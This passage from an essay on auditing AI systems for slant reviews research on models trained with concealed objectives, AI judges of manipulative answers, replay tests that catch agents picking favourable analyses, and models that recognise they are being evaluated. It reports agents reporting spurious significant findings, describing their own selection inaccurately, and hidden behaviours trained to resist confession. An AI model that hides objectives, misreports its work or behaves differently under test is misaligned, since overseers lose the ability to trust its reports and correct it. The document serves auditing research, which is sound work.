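For an AI system, the closest substitutes for Irving's speeches, diaries and associates are its instructions, training data and internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The instructions and training data can show what people wanted from the model, and the internal activity might show an aim that nobody wrote down.

Researchers can test how well auditors use this evidence by training a hidden objective into a model and asking the auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did so in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model came to pursue high scores from reward models, even through habits that its training had never rewarded. They also trained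 it to conceal this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only converse with the model and didn't find the objective. One failure doesn't prove that conversation is inadequate, but Sheshadri and colleagues report that conversation alone was also insufficient in another such exercise, in which some models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

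Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could run the exercise many times. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions of each, for 56 models in all. Several of the behaviours are close to what an auditor of historical or political writing would look for, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. Additional training made the models much less likely to confess.

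The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Investigator's tools or type of model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only, all models | 35.5% |
| Best tool added, all models | 58.0% |
| Easiest models, average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest models, average across tools | 22.2% |

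The best tool removed the chat format and had the model continue many pieces of plain text, some of which brought out things it withheld when answering as an assistant. This required no access to the model's internal activity. Tools that read or altered that activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it slightly on those with the strongest training against confession. They could still make a large difference in particular cases. On one model, the investigator identified the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 15 with the plain-text method.

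Success also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. The behaviour was easiest to find in models trained on invented documents that described it, and hardest in models trained on sample conversations that displayed it. An auditor of a commercial model won't know which kind is the better comparison. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better than these figures suggest, but ten guesses is generous. All 56 models had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

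A more basic reason for caution is that planted objectives may be unusually easy to find. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour leaves traces of the planted idea in its internal activity, even when nothing in the conversation calls for it. Researchers have recovered a secret word from a model by looking for active concepts that appeared nowhere in the text. A slant that grew out of ordinary training might be more diffuse, and its cause might be a feature of the prompt itself, which a search for concepts absent from the text would miss.

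Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading a model's internal activity, using behaviours that nobody had planted in the model. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool describes internal activity in ordinary sentences, and its descriptions included the link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered behaviour.

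This is discouraging, though the behaviours were mostly oddities such as misreading code, and a real hidden objective might be easier to detect. Researchers can also study such oddities without internal tools, by changing the prompt and running the model again. Internal evidence would be most valuable where no such experiment is possible, but in those cases nobody can check whether the tools are right.

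An unplanned objective also leaves less documentary evidence. Someone who instructs or trains a model to favour one side has to write the instruction or collect the training examples, but there is no such record of a slant that emerged from thousands of raters' preferences.

| Gray's ground | What it assumed about the author | How well it transfers to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence of errors | One person made all the errors, and honest errors would scatter | Well as evidence of slant, if the version and system prompt stay fixed; poorly as evidence of intent |
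| Gross errors | An expert would not make them by accident | Poorly, unless the errors cluster on one side |
| Weak explanations | The author knows his own reasons | Poorly; changing the supposed cause is a better test |
| Double standards | The same author judged comparable evidence | Well as evidence of slant, but someone else may have supplied the belief |
| Concessions and retractions | The author gives way only to evidence, and remembers doing so | Poorly, unless the model keeps correct answers under the same pressure |
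| Outside evidence | Private records show what the author believed | Well for instructions and training records; uncertain for internal activity |

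## Can a checklist catch slant in a single answer?

The court's tests that transfer best to AI systems require material that most readers don't have. Counting one-sided errors requires many answers, and exposing a double standard requires asking the question again with the sides swapped. Someone who asks a chatbot about a massacre usually has only one answer, but a reader or a computer program could compare it in seconds with a published list of the signs of pseudohistory.

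### Signs that show in the text

A reader can apply four of the eight criteria in The Skeptic's Dictionary without checking any sources. These are alleging a plot to suppress the text's claims, denying that historical truth exists, ranking rival accounts by their politics, and treating a legend as fact. A fifth, accepting a possibility as the truth, can only partly be applied this way. A reader can see "could have" become "did" a page later, but not whether the change serves an agenda.

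The other three criteria require outside knowledge. A reader has to know what other documents exist to tell whether a writer has cited only the convenient ones, and has to know the evidence against an ancient historian to tell whether the writer has trusted that historian too readily. The third criterion concerns the writer's motive.

A careful pseudohistorian can easily leave out the visible signs. Critics of *Arming America* found miscounted inventories, missing data and a shortened quotation, none of which shows in the wording. Visible signs also appear in accurate answers. Soviet officials hid the explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym in 1957, so a good account of it has to allege a cover-up. The museum label that one model wrote instead, about an invented dam burst, alleged no cover-up and would pass the checklist.

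Chen, Leitch and colleagues (2026), in *Red Flags and Cherry Picking*, studied a text that was slanted but well sourced. Incels, or "involuntary celibates", are an online community of misogynistic men who believe that looks alone decide romantic success. Their "Scientific Blackpill" wiki page has about 117,000 words and 578 sources, and it describes its tone as neutral. The researchers read every source and found that 68% were peer-reviewed articles, and that the page's descriptions of the research were usually accurate or only partly misleading.

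Most of the slant came from how the page interpreted the findings. One entry gives a fairly accurate 311-word summary of a survey about sex in long relationships, followed by a 1,010-word discussion that attributes women's loss of interest to men opening up and revealing their flaws. The loaded language is easy to spot, including a section called "Cucks", but the researchers had to read the studies to see where the page had overstated a result or left out its context. They knew what kind of page they were reading and didn't code an ordinary review article for comparison, so it isn't clear how many distortions they would have found in honest work.

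### The marks of denialism

*Denialism* (Diethelm and McKee, 2009) offers a shorter list. It describes denialism as the concerted use of some or all of five techniques: alleging conspiracies, relying on fake experts, cherry-picking evidence, demanding impossible certainty and arguing fallaciously. It draws on an earlier definition, in which denialists create the appearance of a legitimate debate where there is none, so a checker has to know that a question is settled before using the label. That requirement is reasonable for the Holocaust or for smoking and cancer, but the label doesn't help with questions that historians still argue about. *The Denialism Frame* (West, 2016), a guest post on a climate-sceptic blog, calls the framework "inadequately testable". Climate sceptics have an obvious reason to dislike the framework, but the objection has some force where the right answer is in doubt.

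John Cook, who studies climate misinformation, expanded the five techniques into a longer taxonomy. In *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation*, Zanartu, Cook and colleagues (2024) used this taxonomy to train a program to recognise 12 fallacies. On 256 test passages, the program had an average F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged passages that have the fault) and recall (the share of faulty passages that the program finds).

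It did best on faults in the wording, scoring 1.00 for fake experts, 0.90 for anecdotes and 0.80 for conspiracy theories. It scored only 0.53 for ignoring relevant evidence. Half of the passages it put in that category belonged elsewhere, and it missed 44% of the passages that did belong.

The classifier's score for cherry-picking was higher, at 0.77, although cherry-picking also depends on what the writer left out. It may have learned the wording of familiar climate myths. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025) tested six models on 29 datasets of climate texts and found that many of the tasks relied heavily on keywords. A program that has learned such keywords would be of little use in a dispute about Ottoman history.

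A more serious problem is that every test passage was misinformation. The classifier had to pick one of the 12 fallacies and had no category for honest text, so its score doesn't measure how often it would find a fallacy in honest text.

A newer test, *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026), does include honest claims, though it sorts claims by what they assert rather than by technique. Competing systems had to match social media claims with 27 narratives of climate denial or mark them as free of disinformation. About 72% of the 958 claims were free of it. The best average F1 score across the categories was 0.625. The systems assigned too few labels (4.8% of predictions) more often than too many (0.6%), and their most common mistake was to find no disinformation in claims that contained it.

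People can apply the taxonomy by hand, but it may lead them to find fault with almost anything. In *Identifying Flawed Reasoning in Contrarian Claims about Climate Change*, Flack, Cook and colleagues (2026) analysed 46 claims by opponents of mainstream climate science. They found a fallacy in every one, and 42 depended on a faulty unstated premise. For example, some glaciers are growing, but concluding from this that glaciers are fine assumes that growth anywhere means there is no problem.

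This method explains well how a true statement can mislead, but as a detector it would flag too many people. Flack and colleagues added whatever premise would make an argument logically valid, and when an argument supported only a probable conclusion, they replaced it with another example. Historians mostly argue for probable conclusions. Gray's inference of intent from Irving's one-sided errors would be valid only with a false premise such as "honest authors never make one-sided errors".

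### Testing AI judges on single answers

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested directly whether AI judges can find covert influence in one answer. They use the term "hidden intentions" for covert agendas in a model's output, and they list ten categories:

- **Strategic vagueness:** hedging to avoid a claim that anyone could check
- **Authority bias:** claiming expertise or credentials without justification
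- **Safetyism:** refusing or moralising about legitimate questions
- **Simulated consensus:** inventing agreement ("most people think")
- **Unsafe coding:** suggesting insecure programs for the sake of convenience
- **Commercial manipulation:** promoting a product without disclosing it
- **Political manipulation:** favouring an ideology while appearing neutral
- **Selective personalisation:** reinforcing what the user already believes
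- **Emotional manipulation:** using guilt, fear or affection to influence the user
- **Disinformation and bias:** presenting false or skewed information with confidence

The word "intentions" is too strong for some of these categories, since insecure code and timid refusals are often accidental. The researchers gave three models five prompts per category to show that all ten occur in publicly available models, and every model produced at least one example. But some prompts practically requested the behaviour. For example, one addressed the model as a licensed pharmacist, and the researchers counted it as authority bias when the model answered as one.

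The main test required answers already known to be manipulative or clean. The researchers set up two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, to give manipulative answers on a chosen topic and normal answers otherwise. For commercial manipulation, the models promoted Mercedes when users asked about cars, or Lenovo when they asked about laptops. For political manipulation, they promoted far-right views on immigration or far-left views on equality. There were 400 prompts in each category, 4,000 in all, and about half of the answers were manipulative. Three people labelled a tenth of the answers without knowing which were which. Their majority verdict matched the intended label for 87.5% to 100% of the answers, depending on the category.

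Simple classifiers failed when the topic changed, for instance when one trained to recognise overcautious answers about pizza was tested on answers about plants. In several categories, the F1 score fell below 0.15.

The researchers then used language models as judges. In one version of the test, they described the one category to look for. In another, they asked only whether the answer was manipulative in any way. They also gave three of the judges a prompt with all ten definitions, in effect a checklist.

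An AI judge can err by flagging clean answers (false positives) or by missing manipulative ones (false negatives). Without a category to look for, GPT-4.1 flagged 19% of the clean answers and missed 20% of the manipulative ones. Other judges erred mostly in one direction. OpenAI's o3 flagged only 3% of clean answers but missed 52% of manipulative ones, while Claude Opus 4 flagged 66% of clean answers and missed 2% of manipulative ones.

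### How many flags are right?

In the test set, where half the answers were manipulative, about 81% of GPT-4.1's flags were right. Manipulative answers are probably much rarer in ordinary use, and precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all answers that really are manipulative:

precision = (share caught × prevalence) / (share caught × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

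Suppose 100 out of 10,000 answers are manipulative. GPT-4.1 flags 80 of them, along with 1,881 of the 9,900 clean answers, so only 80 of its 1,961 flags, or about 4%, are right. When given the category, it flags 88 manipulative answers and 990 clean ones, so about 8% of its flags are right.

| AI judge | What the prompt described | Clean answers flagged | Manipulative answers missed | Flags that are right, if 1 answer in 100 is manipulative |
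|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No category | 19% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten categories | 29% | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | The right category | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | No category | 10% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten categories | 21% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | The right category | 11% | 18% | 7% |
| o3 | No category | 3% | 52% | 14% |
| o3 | All ten categories | 13% | 33% | 5% |
| o3 | The right category | 10% | 22% | 7% |

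At this prevalence, the checklist makes all three judges' flags less reliable. With it, GPT-4.1 raises 11 more correct flags and 990 more false ones among these 10,000 answers. Srivastav and colleagues report that the checklist's ten definitions improved detection, and they did by F1 score on a test set that is half manipulative. But ten definitions also give a judge more reasons to flag an answer. Some of the false positives may be deserved, because an answer without the planted fault could have one of the other nine and still be scored as clean.

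GPT-5.4, the newest judge in the study, did not close the gap. Without a category, it flagged fewer clean answers than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative ones. Anyone relying on these rates would first have to test the stronger models released since. Those models would need to be much more accurate than the judges in the study. For half the flags to be right at this prevalence, a judge that catches 80% of manipulative answers could flag only about 0.8% of clean ones.

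The averages combine categories with very different results. Political manipulation is probably the closest to slanted history, and the results there are encouraging. Given a description of that category, GPT-5.4 caught 96% of the manipulative answers and flagged 0.6% of the clean ones, so about 63% of its flags would be right. But the 0.6% comes from only one or two flagged answers, and the manipulative answers promoted extremist views, which are easy to detect.

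Strategic vagueness is closer to the euphemism and omission that Ortu and colleagues found in models' accounts of atrocities. GPT-5.4 missed 99.5% of the vague answers when it was given no category to look for, and 97% when it was given the checklist. When it was given only the description of vagueness, it still missed 53%.

All the planted manipulation was overt, and each answer stood alone. Srivastav and colleagues therefore expect AI judges to do worse at detecting the subtler influence of real systems.

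### Readers as judges

Human readers could check answers instead, but their politics affect what they notice. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. For 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, but Republicans perceived a stronger lean. Agreement between the parties is better evidence of a slant than complaints from one side. But the ratings still measure how far an answer is from what readers regard as the middle, and an accurate answer can be far from it.

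Readers also seem to react more to the subject of a claim than to the technique behind it. Flack and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Lieu and others in which participants rated 30 misleading claims about climate change, combining five subjects with six fallacies. The subject affected how true a claim seemed, but the type of fallacy had no overall effect. Readers split most along political lines over claims that attacked climate scientists or climate solutions. The experiment measured belief in misinformation, not perceived slant in AI answers, but its results suggest that untrained readers don't work through a mental checklist of fallacies.

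Expertise doesn't solve the problem, since most of the reviewers with PhD-level training passed analyses by agents with opposed beliefs. Specialists also disagree about how to label the faults in a claim. An earlier team that included Cook identified misrepresentation in the claim that species can adapt to climate change, while Flack and colleagues found cherry-picking and other faults.

### Honest revision and the choice of what to audit

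Checklists can also lead people to condemn honest dissent. The catalogue of climate claims that Flack and colleagues analysed includes the claim that carbon capture is unproven, which they describe as a topic of legitimate scholarly debate. The catalogue was meant for sorting arguments, and they repeat its compilers' warning that a claim in it isn't necessarily misinformation. Yet Abu Ahmad and colleagues took the categories for their detector from the same catalogue and called them "disinformation narratives".

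Historians who revise an accepted account run a similar risk, because they often have to argue that their predecessors ignored evidence. Before the genetic tests, a writer who argued that racism had led historians to dismiss the Hemings family's account of Jefferson would have nearly met the criterion about suppression. Readers may not be able to tell this kind of revision from pseudohistory. *Public Debate, Scientific Skepticism, and Science Denial* (2017), an article in *Skeptical Inquirer*, acknowledges that the public may not always see the line between scepticism and denial.

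Defenders of checklists can reply that a flag can be a reason to check an answer rather than a verdict on it. If an auditor can examine 1,961 of the 10,000 answers, choosing at random would turn up about 20 manipulative ones, while examining those that GPT-4.1 flagged would turn up 80, four times as many, even though 96% of the flags are wrong. False alarms do little harm if they only lead someone to open the sources and nobody publishes the list of flagged answers.

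The other 20 manipulative answers are among the 8,039 that GPT-4.1 passed. If all ten kinds of manipulation were equally common, nearly half of those 20 would be vague answers, because GPT-4.1 missed 96% of that kind. An auditor who examined only flagged answers could conclude that a model never softens an atrocity, when GPT-4.1 had failed to recognise the softening. Auditors should also examine a random sample of the answers that passed.

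## What can be learned by running the system again?

In a replay, an auditor runs a language model again on the same or altered inputs to see how its choices change. No court could have tested David Irving this way, because he could not have written *Hitler's War* a hundred times from slightly different archives, forgetting each version before he began the next.

### Swapping the sides

Irving trusted weak documents that cleared Hitler and doubted stronger ones that incriminated him. To test a model for a similar double standard, an auditor could write two versions of an unsigned order to burn a village during the Greco-Turkish war of 1919–22, one given by a Greek officer and the other by a Turkish officer. The auditor would show each version to the model in a hundred fresh conversations and ask how far a historian should rely on it. Both versions have the same defects, so a model without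 a double standard should mention these defects about equally often in each. The countries have to be real for a slant towards Greece or Turkey to show up, but the village should be invented, because the model could reasonably bring in what other documents say about a real one.

Anthropic applies a political version of this test to its chatbot, Claude. It published the test in November 2025, during the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic wanted Claude to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare, and then to argue the opposite. The test has 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source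 political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. A Claude model grades the answers for even-handedness, for how well they acknowledge opposing perspectives, and for refusals.

*Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, both later models. OpenAI's own test found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of the company's earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

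Both companies graded their own products. Anthropic also rewards Claude in training for treating political views evenly, which is what the test measures. To check the grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

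A model with a high score can still be slanted. If 95% of the 1,350 pairs are even, about 68 aren't, and the score is the same whether those 68 split equally between left and right or all favour one side. A sycophantic model could also score well by arguing enthusiastically for whichever side the user requests, although the measure of opposing perspectives should catch some of this. Equal treatment is the right standard only where both sides have comparable evidence. A model that argued for and against the reality of the Holocaust with equal depth would get full marks, even though treating the two sides equally would be a serious failure. Anthropic concedes, in a passage that Axios quotes, that political bias has no agreed definition.

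The paired prompts compare the effort a model puts into each side's case, whereas the judge in the Irving case compared how sceptically Irving treated each side's documents. A closer equivalent would be to show a model two studies with identical methods and opposite conclusions, and ask whether the methods are sound. Miao and colleagues' AI reviewer treated agents with opposed beliefs about equally, but it wasn't tested this way, because the summaries it read apparently left out the results.

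An auditor could add the result to each summary, once as reported and once reversed. Suppose a reviewer passed an analysis 90 times out of 100 when it found that immigration weakens support for welfare, and 60 times out of 100 when it found the opposite. Only the conclusion could explain the difference, but that wouldn't prove a slant, because a reviewer with good evidence for one answer is right to look harder at a study that contradicts it. The test is most informative on questions where the existing evidence is balanced.

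### How unusual is the reported result?

A replay can also show what else an analyst might have reported. Miao and colleagues' m-value measures how extreme a result is among those of other defensible analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If 20 out of 1,000 alternative analyses give an estimate at least as low as the reported one, m is 2 × 0.02, or 0.04. Doubling the share allows for extreme results in either direction, which is also the usual practice with p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. Unlike the p-value, which treats the analysis as fixed and the data as variable, the m-value is based on how the analysis of the same data could have varied.

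Calculating an m-value requires a large collection of alternative analyses. Miao and colleagues' Agentic Bootstrap builds this collection by repeating the persona experiment with neutral agents added and keeping every statistical model that passes review, including those the agents did not report. The collection for immigration and welfare cost about $100.

The middle 95% of the results had Z-statistics between −5.3 and 2.9. Defensible analyses of the same dataset therefore ranged from strong evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare to fairly strong evidence that it increases support. The range of estimates was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, the margin of uncertainty that a single analysis reports.

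Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for the analyses that human teams had reported in the earlier immigration study. If the teams had drawn at random from the agents' range, 5% of their analyses would have fallen in its most extreme 5%, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the humans' and 16.7% of the agents' fell in that extreme 5%.

This suggests that the teams reported selectively, but unusual methods could also explain the extreme results. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that didn't appear in the agents' collection, and an author can get an extreme result from such a method without having searched for a convenient answer.

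The m-value is also better at detecting some slanted authors than others. Most of the agents' estimates were negative, so an author who wanted a negative result could report an ordinary one. A Z-statistic of 3 lies outside the agents' range, but one of −3, which is just as significant, lies well inside it. An author who opposed immigration could therefore try a hundred analyses and report a convenient one without being detected.

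The choice of personas also affects m. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make an extreme result look normal. In the example with 1,000 analyses, suppose the new persona adds 200 more, 50 of which are at least as low as the reported result. The share of analyses at least that low rises from 20 in 1,000 to 70 in 1,200, and m rises from 0.04 to about 0.12, although neither the data nor the reported analysis has changed.

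Newer agents may not respond to personas at all. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the persona experiment on a corrected version of the data. With the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were much as before, with 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reporting significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reporting significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. This is reassuring about the newer models, but it weakens the Agentic Bootstrap, which relies on opposed personas to explore different analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues also found that the original study's text gives the agents' gap in Z-statistics as 5.7 but its figure shows 4.2, which would make the gap about seven times the human one rather than nine.

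### Would the agent make the same choice on different data?

Gunsilius and colleagues keep the agent's instructions the same and change the data to see whether the agent would have chosen the same analysis if its result had been less impressive.

A p-value is reliable only if the result didn't influence the choice of analysis. Suppose an agent can report analysis A or analysis B, and the probability that it reports A is 1 minus A's p-value. It reports A 99% of the time when the p-value is 0.01, and half the time when it is 0.5. Across 10,000 datasets with no real effect, the agent reports A in half of them, or 5,000. A's p-value is 0.05 or less in 500 of the 10,000, and the agent reports A in about 97.5% of those, or 488. So about 9.8% of its reports of A look significant, almost twice the 5% expected by chance.

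The selection multiplier is the rate at which the agent chooses an analysis when the result looks at least as good as the reported one, divided by the rate at which it chooses that analysis overall. Here it is 97.5% / 50%, or 1.95. Multiplying the p-value of 0.05 by 1.95 gives a corrected p-value of 0.0975. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

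Real agents don't follow a known formula, so Gunsilius and colleagues estimate the multiplier by replay:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports an analysis with a p-value of *p*.
2. The researchers draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's program on each one.
3. They separate the favourable samples, where the p-value is *p* or lower, from the rest.
4. They give each sample to a fresh copy of the agent, with the original instructions, and record whether it chooses the same analysis.

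If the agent repeats its choice on a share *a* of the favourable samples and a share *b* of the others, then

corrected p-value = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In one application, GPT-6-Luna received the immigration data and a request from a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted to "lead with the most compelling finding". The agent ran the same regression on six measures of support for welfare. It chose the one about government responsibility for the unemployed because, according to its log, that had "the clearest negative estimate". It reported that support was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123).

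The researchers replayed the agent on 1,000 samples, each containing 16 of the 46 countries. In 500 of these, the favourable samples, the original analysis looked at least as significant as it first had. The agent chose that analysis in 79 of the favourable samples (15.8%) and 32 of the 500 others (6.4%). If there were no real effect, only 1.23% of datasets would be favourable, so the overall rate is 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4%, or about 6.5%. The agent was therefore 2.42 times as likely to choose the analysis in favourable samples as it was overall. After correcting for this selection, the p-value is 0.0299, so the finding is still significant.

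After the first regression, the agent wrote in its log that running the others was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". An auditor who relied on that explanation would have missed the selection, which the replays revealed without anyone needing to know what the agent thought it was doing.

The multiplier doesn't show a political slant, though. The agent gave a pro-immigration client an unwelcome finding, and 11 of 20 runs with an anti-immigration version of the request led with the same analysis. It seems to have preferred strong results, whichever side they helped. To test for a political lean, an auditor would also have to compare how often the agent kept analyses with positive estimates and how often it kept those with negative ones.

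### Compelling findings where there was nothing to find

Gunsilius and colleagues also tested agents on data where any significant finding had to be false. They simulated 2,000-participant trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything. The codebook listed nine outcomes, including earnings, debt and self-rated health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers prompted the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study.

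A single test chosen in advance would be significant in about 5% of such datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. The prompt pushed the agents towards a positive finding, so these figures are weak evidence of what happens when a user simply asks whether the programme worked. But it also included an instruction to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, and a busy researcher might make a similar request without meaning to invite p-hacking.

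After correction, GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings fell from 98% to 5.1%. The researchers repeated the test with data from three published economics studies. They shuffled the treatment or invented one, so there was again nothing to find. In this test, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9% after correction.

The correction also discards some true findings. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected results were significant 49.5% of the time. With a larger effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. The method can also fail to give any estimate, because an agent with many options may never repeat its original choice. In 19 of 99 simulated datasets with no effect, none of GPT-6-Luna's 640 replays repeated its original choice.

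Agents sometimes try to correct for their own searching, but readers cannot rely on these corrections. Given data from a well-known study of minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses it had tried and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On other samples of the same data it counted between 6 and 194 analyses, so the size of the correction depended on the course its search happened to take. Replay gave a corrected p-value of 0.053. In the simulated trials, the agents often made such corrections somewhere in their reports, but never used the corrected p-value for the headline finding.

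The same model can also behave differently on different tasks. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the most significant of about 30 results, and its multiplier was almost exactly 1. It sometimes recognised the study, which might have made it more careful, but disguising the data hardly changed the multiplier. But the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials. An auditor who had seen only the minimum-wage replays would have concluded that it didn't select its results.

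The correction rests on several assumptions. One, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent", is that each copy of the agent can accurately describe its analysis and judge whether it matches the original. An agent suspected of slanting its analysis may be a poor judge of this, as Irving would have been of his own footnotes. For the minimum-wage data, the researchers had GPT-6.1-Sol check the matches that the weaker GPT-6-Luna declared, which is a sensible precaution. Another assumption is that the user wrote the instructions without looking at the results. If a researcher reads a disappointing report and asks the agent to try again, the replays won't include the researcher's part in the selection.

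### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

A person can also use a language model to measure something and adjust the method until it gives the result they want. A historian might have a model sort thousands of letters into loyal and disloyal, and keep rewording the prompt until disloyalty appears to rise in the year that suits their argument. Rerunning the final prompt on the same model would reproduce the result but reveal nothing about the discarded prompts.

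Researchers in other fields guard against this by preregistering their studies, which means publishing a plan before collecting any data. That works badly with a language model, because a researcher can try out the analysis privately before registering it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the prompts, settings and analysis, then running them on the first suitable model released afterwards. Nobody can tune a prompt on a model that doesn't exist yet. In their sample of models from four companies, the median wait for a new one was about ten days.

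The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. In one task, a model had to say which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers presumed that none were, because the reviews predate public chatbots, and counted a false result whenever a model labelled at least 3% as AI. In 17 of 23 such cases, the same prompt and settings didn't produce a false result on the next model. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of the reviews as AI when it received them in batches, and the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled none.

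The other task was to judge which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time, and the researchers counted a false result if a model chose it in at least 53% of 100 pairs. The next model avoided the false result in 32 of 44 cases (73%). But 100 coin tosses give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so if all the false results had been luck, about 69% would have disappeared on the next model anyway. Blocking lucky results is useful, but the food diary task doesn't show that a new model resists a prompt designed to mislead it.

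Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and preregistered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The next eligible model, Grok 4.20, was released six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had produced false results on the previous model did not do so on Grok. Several other combinations did produce false results on Grok, but a researcher couldn't have known in advance which ones to register.

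### Slants that every replay shares

An agent with a constant slant can pass most of these tests. Suppose training has left an agent with a habit of measuring immigration as a stock, which tends to give negative estimates. It will make the same choice on every sample, favourable or not, so its multiplier will be 1 and its p-value won't change. The multiplier can detect an agent that picks whichever method gives the best-looking result, but not one that always uses the method that favours its side.

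The m-value has a similar weakness, because a result will look typical if every agent in the comparison has the habits that produced it. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated the m-value for GPT-6-Luna's finding about immigration and unemployment, using 811 analyses from 60 runs with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts. About 12% of those analyses were at least as negative as the finding, giving an unremarkable m-value of 0.23. Yet the replays on altered data had shown that the agent was selecting its results.

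Using agents from different companies helps only if the agents have different tendencies. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection with OpenAI's Codex in place of Claude Code, the two versions agreed 93% of the time on whether a human analysis fell in the most extreme 5%. This may mean that both collections represent the defensible analyses well. But the two models' training data probably included many of the same papers and textbooks, so the models could also share a preference that those sources don't justify. Preregistering for the next model doesn't help either if that model has the same slant.

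Swapping the sides is more promising here because it compares how a system treats each side. If a model always treats the Turkish officer's order as doubtful and the Greek officer's as credible, the swap would reveal its slant even if every other model shared it.

### Access and suspicion

Replay also requires the system to stay the same. Gunsilius and colleagues held the model, tools and settings fixed, and gave every copy of the agent an identical workspace. Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't do this, so they can't tell whether a change in the answer came from the evidence, the model or chance. A developer or regulator with access to stored versions could distinguish these causes much better, but would still need many runs, since the minimum-wage study alone took 3,000 replays.

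A system may also behave differently if it suspects a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

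A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to measure how often the suspicion affects what a model does. An AI judge working from the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can adjust audit results to allow for the effect.

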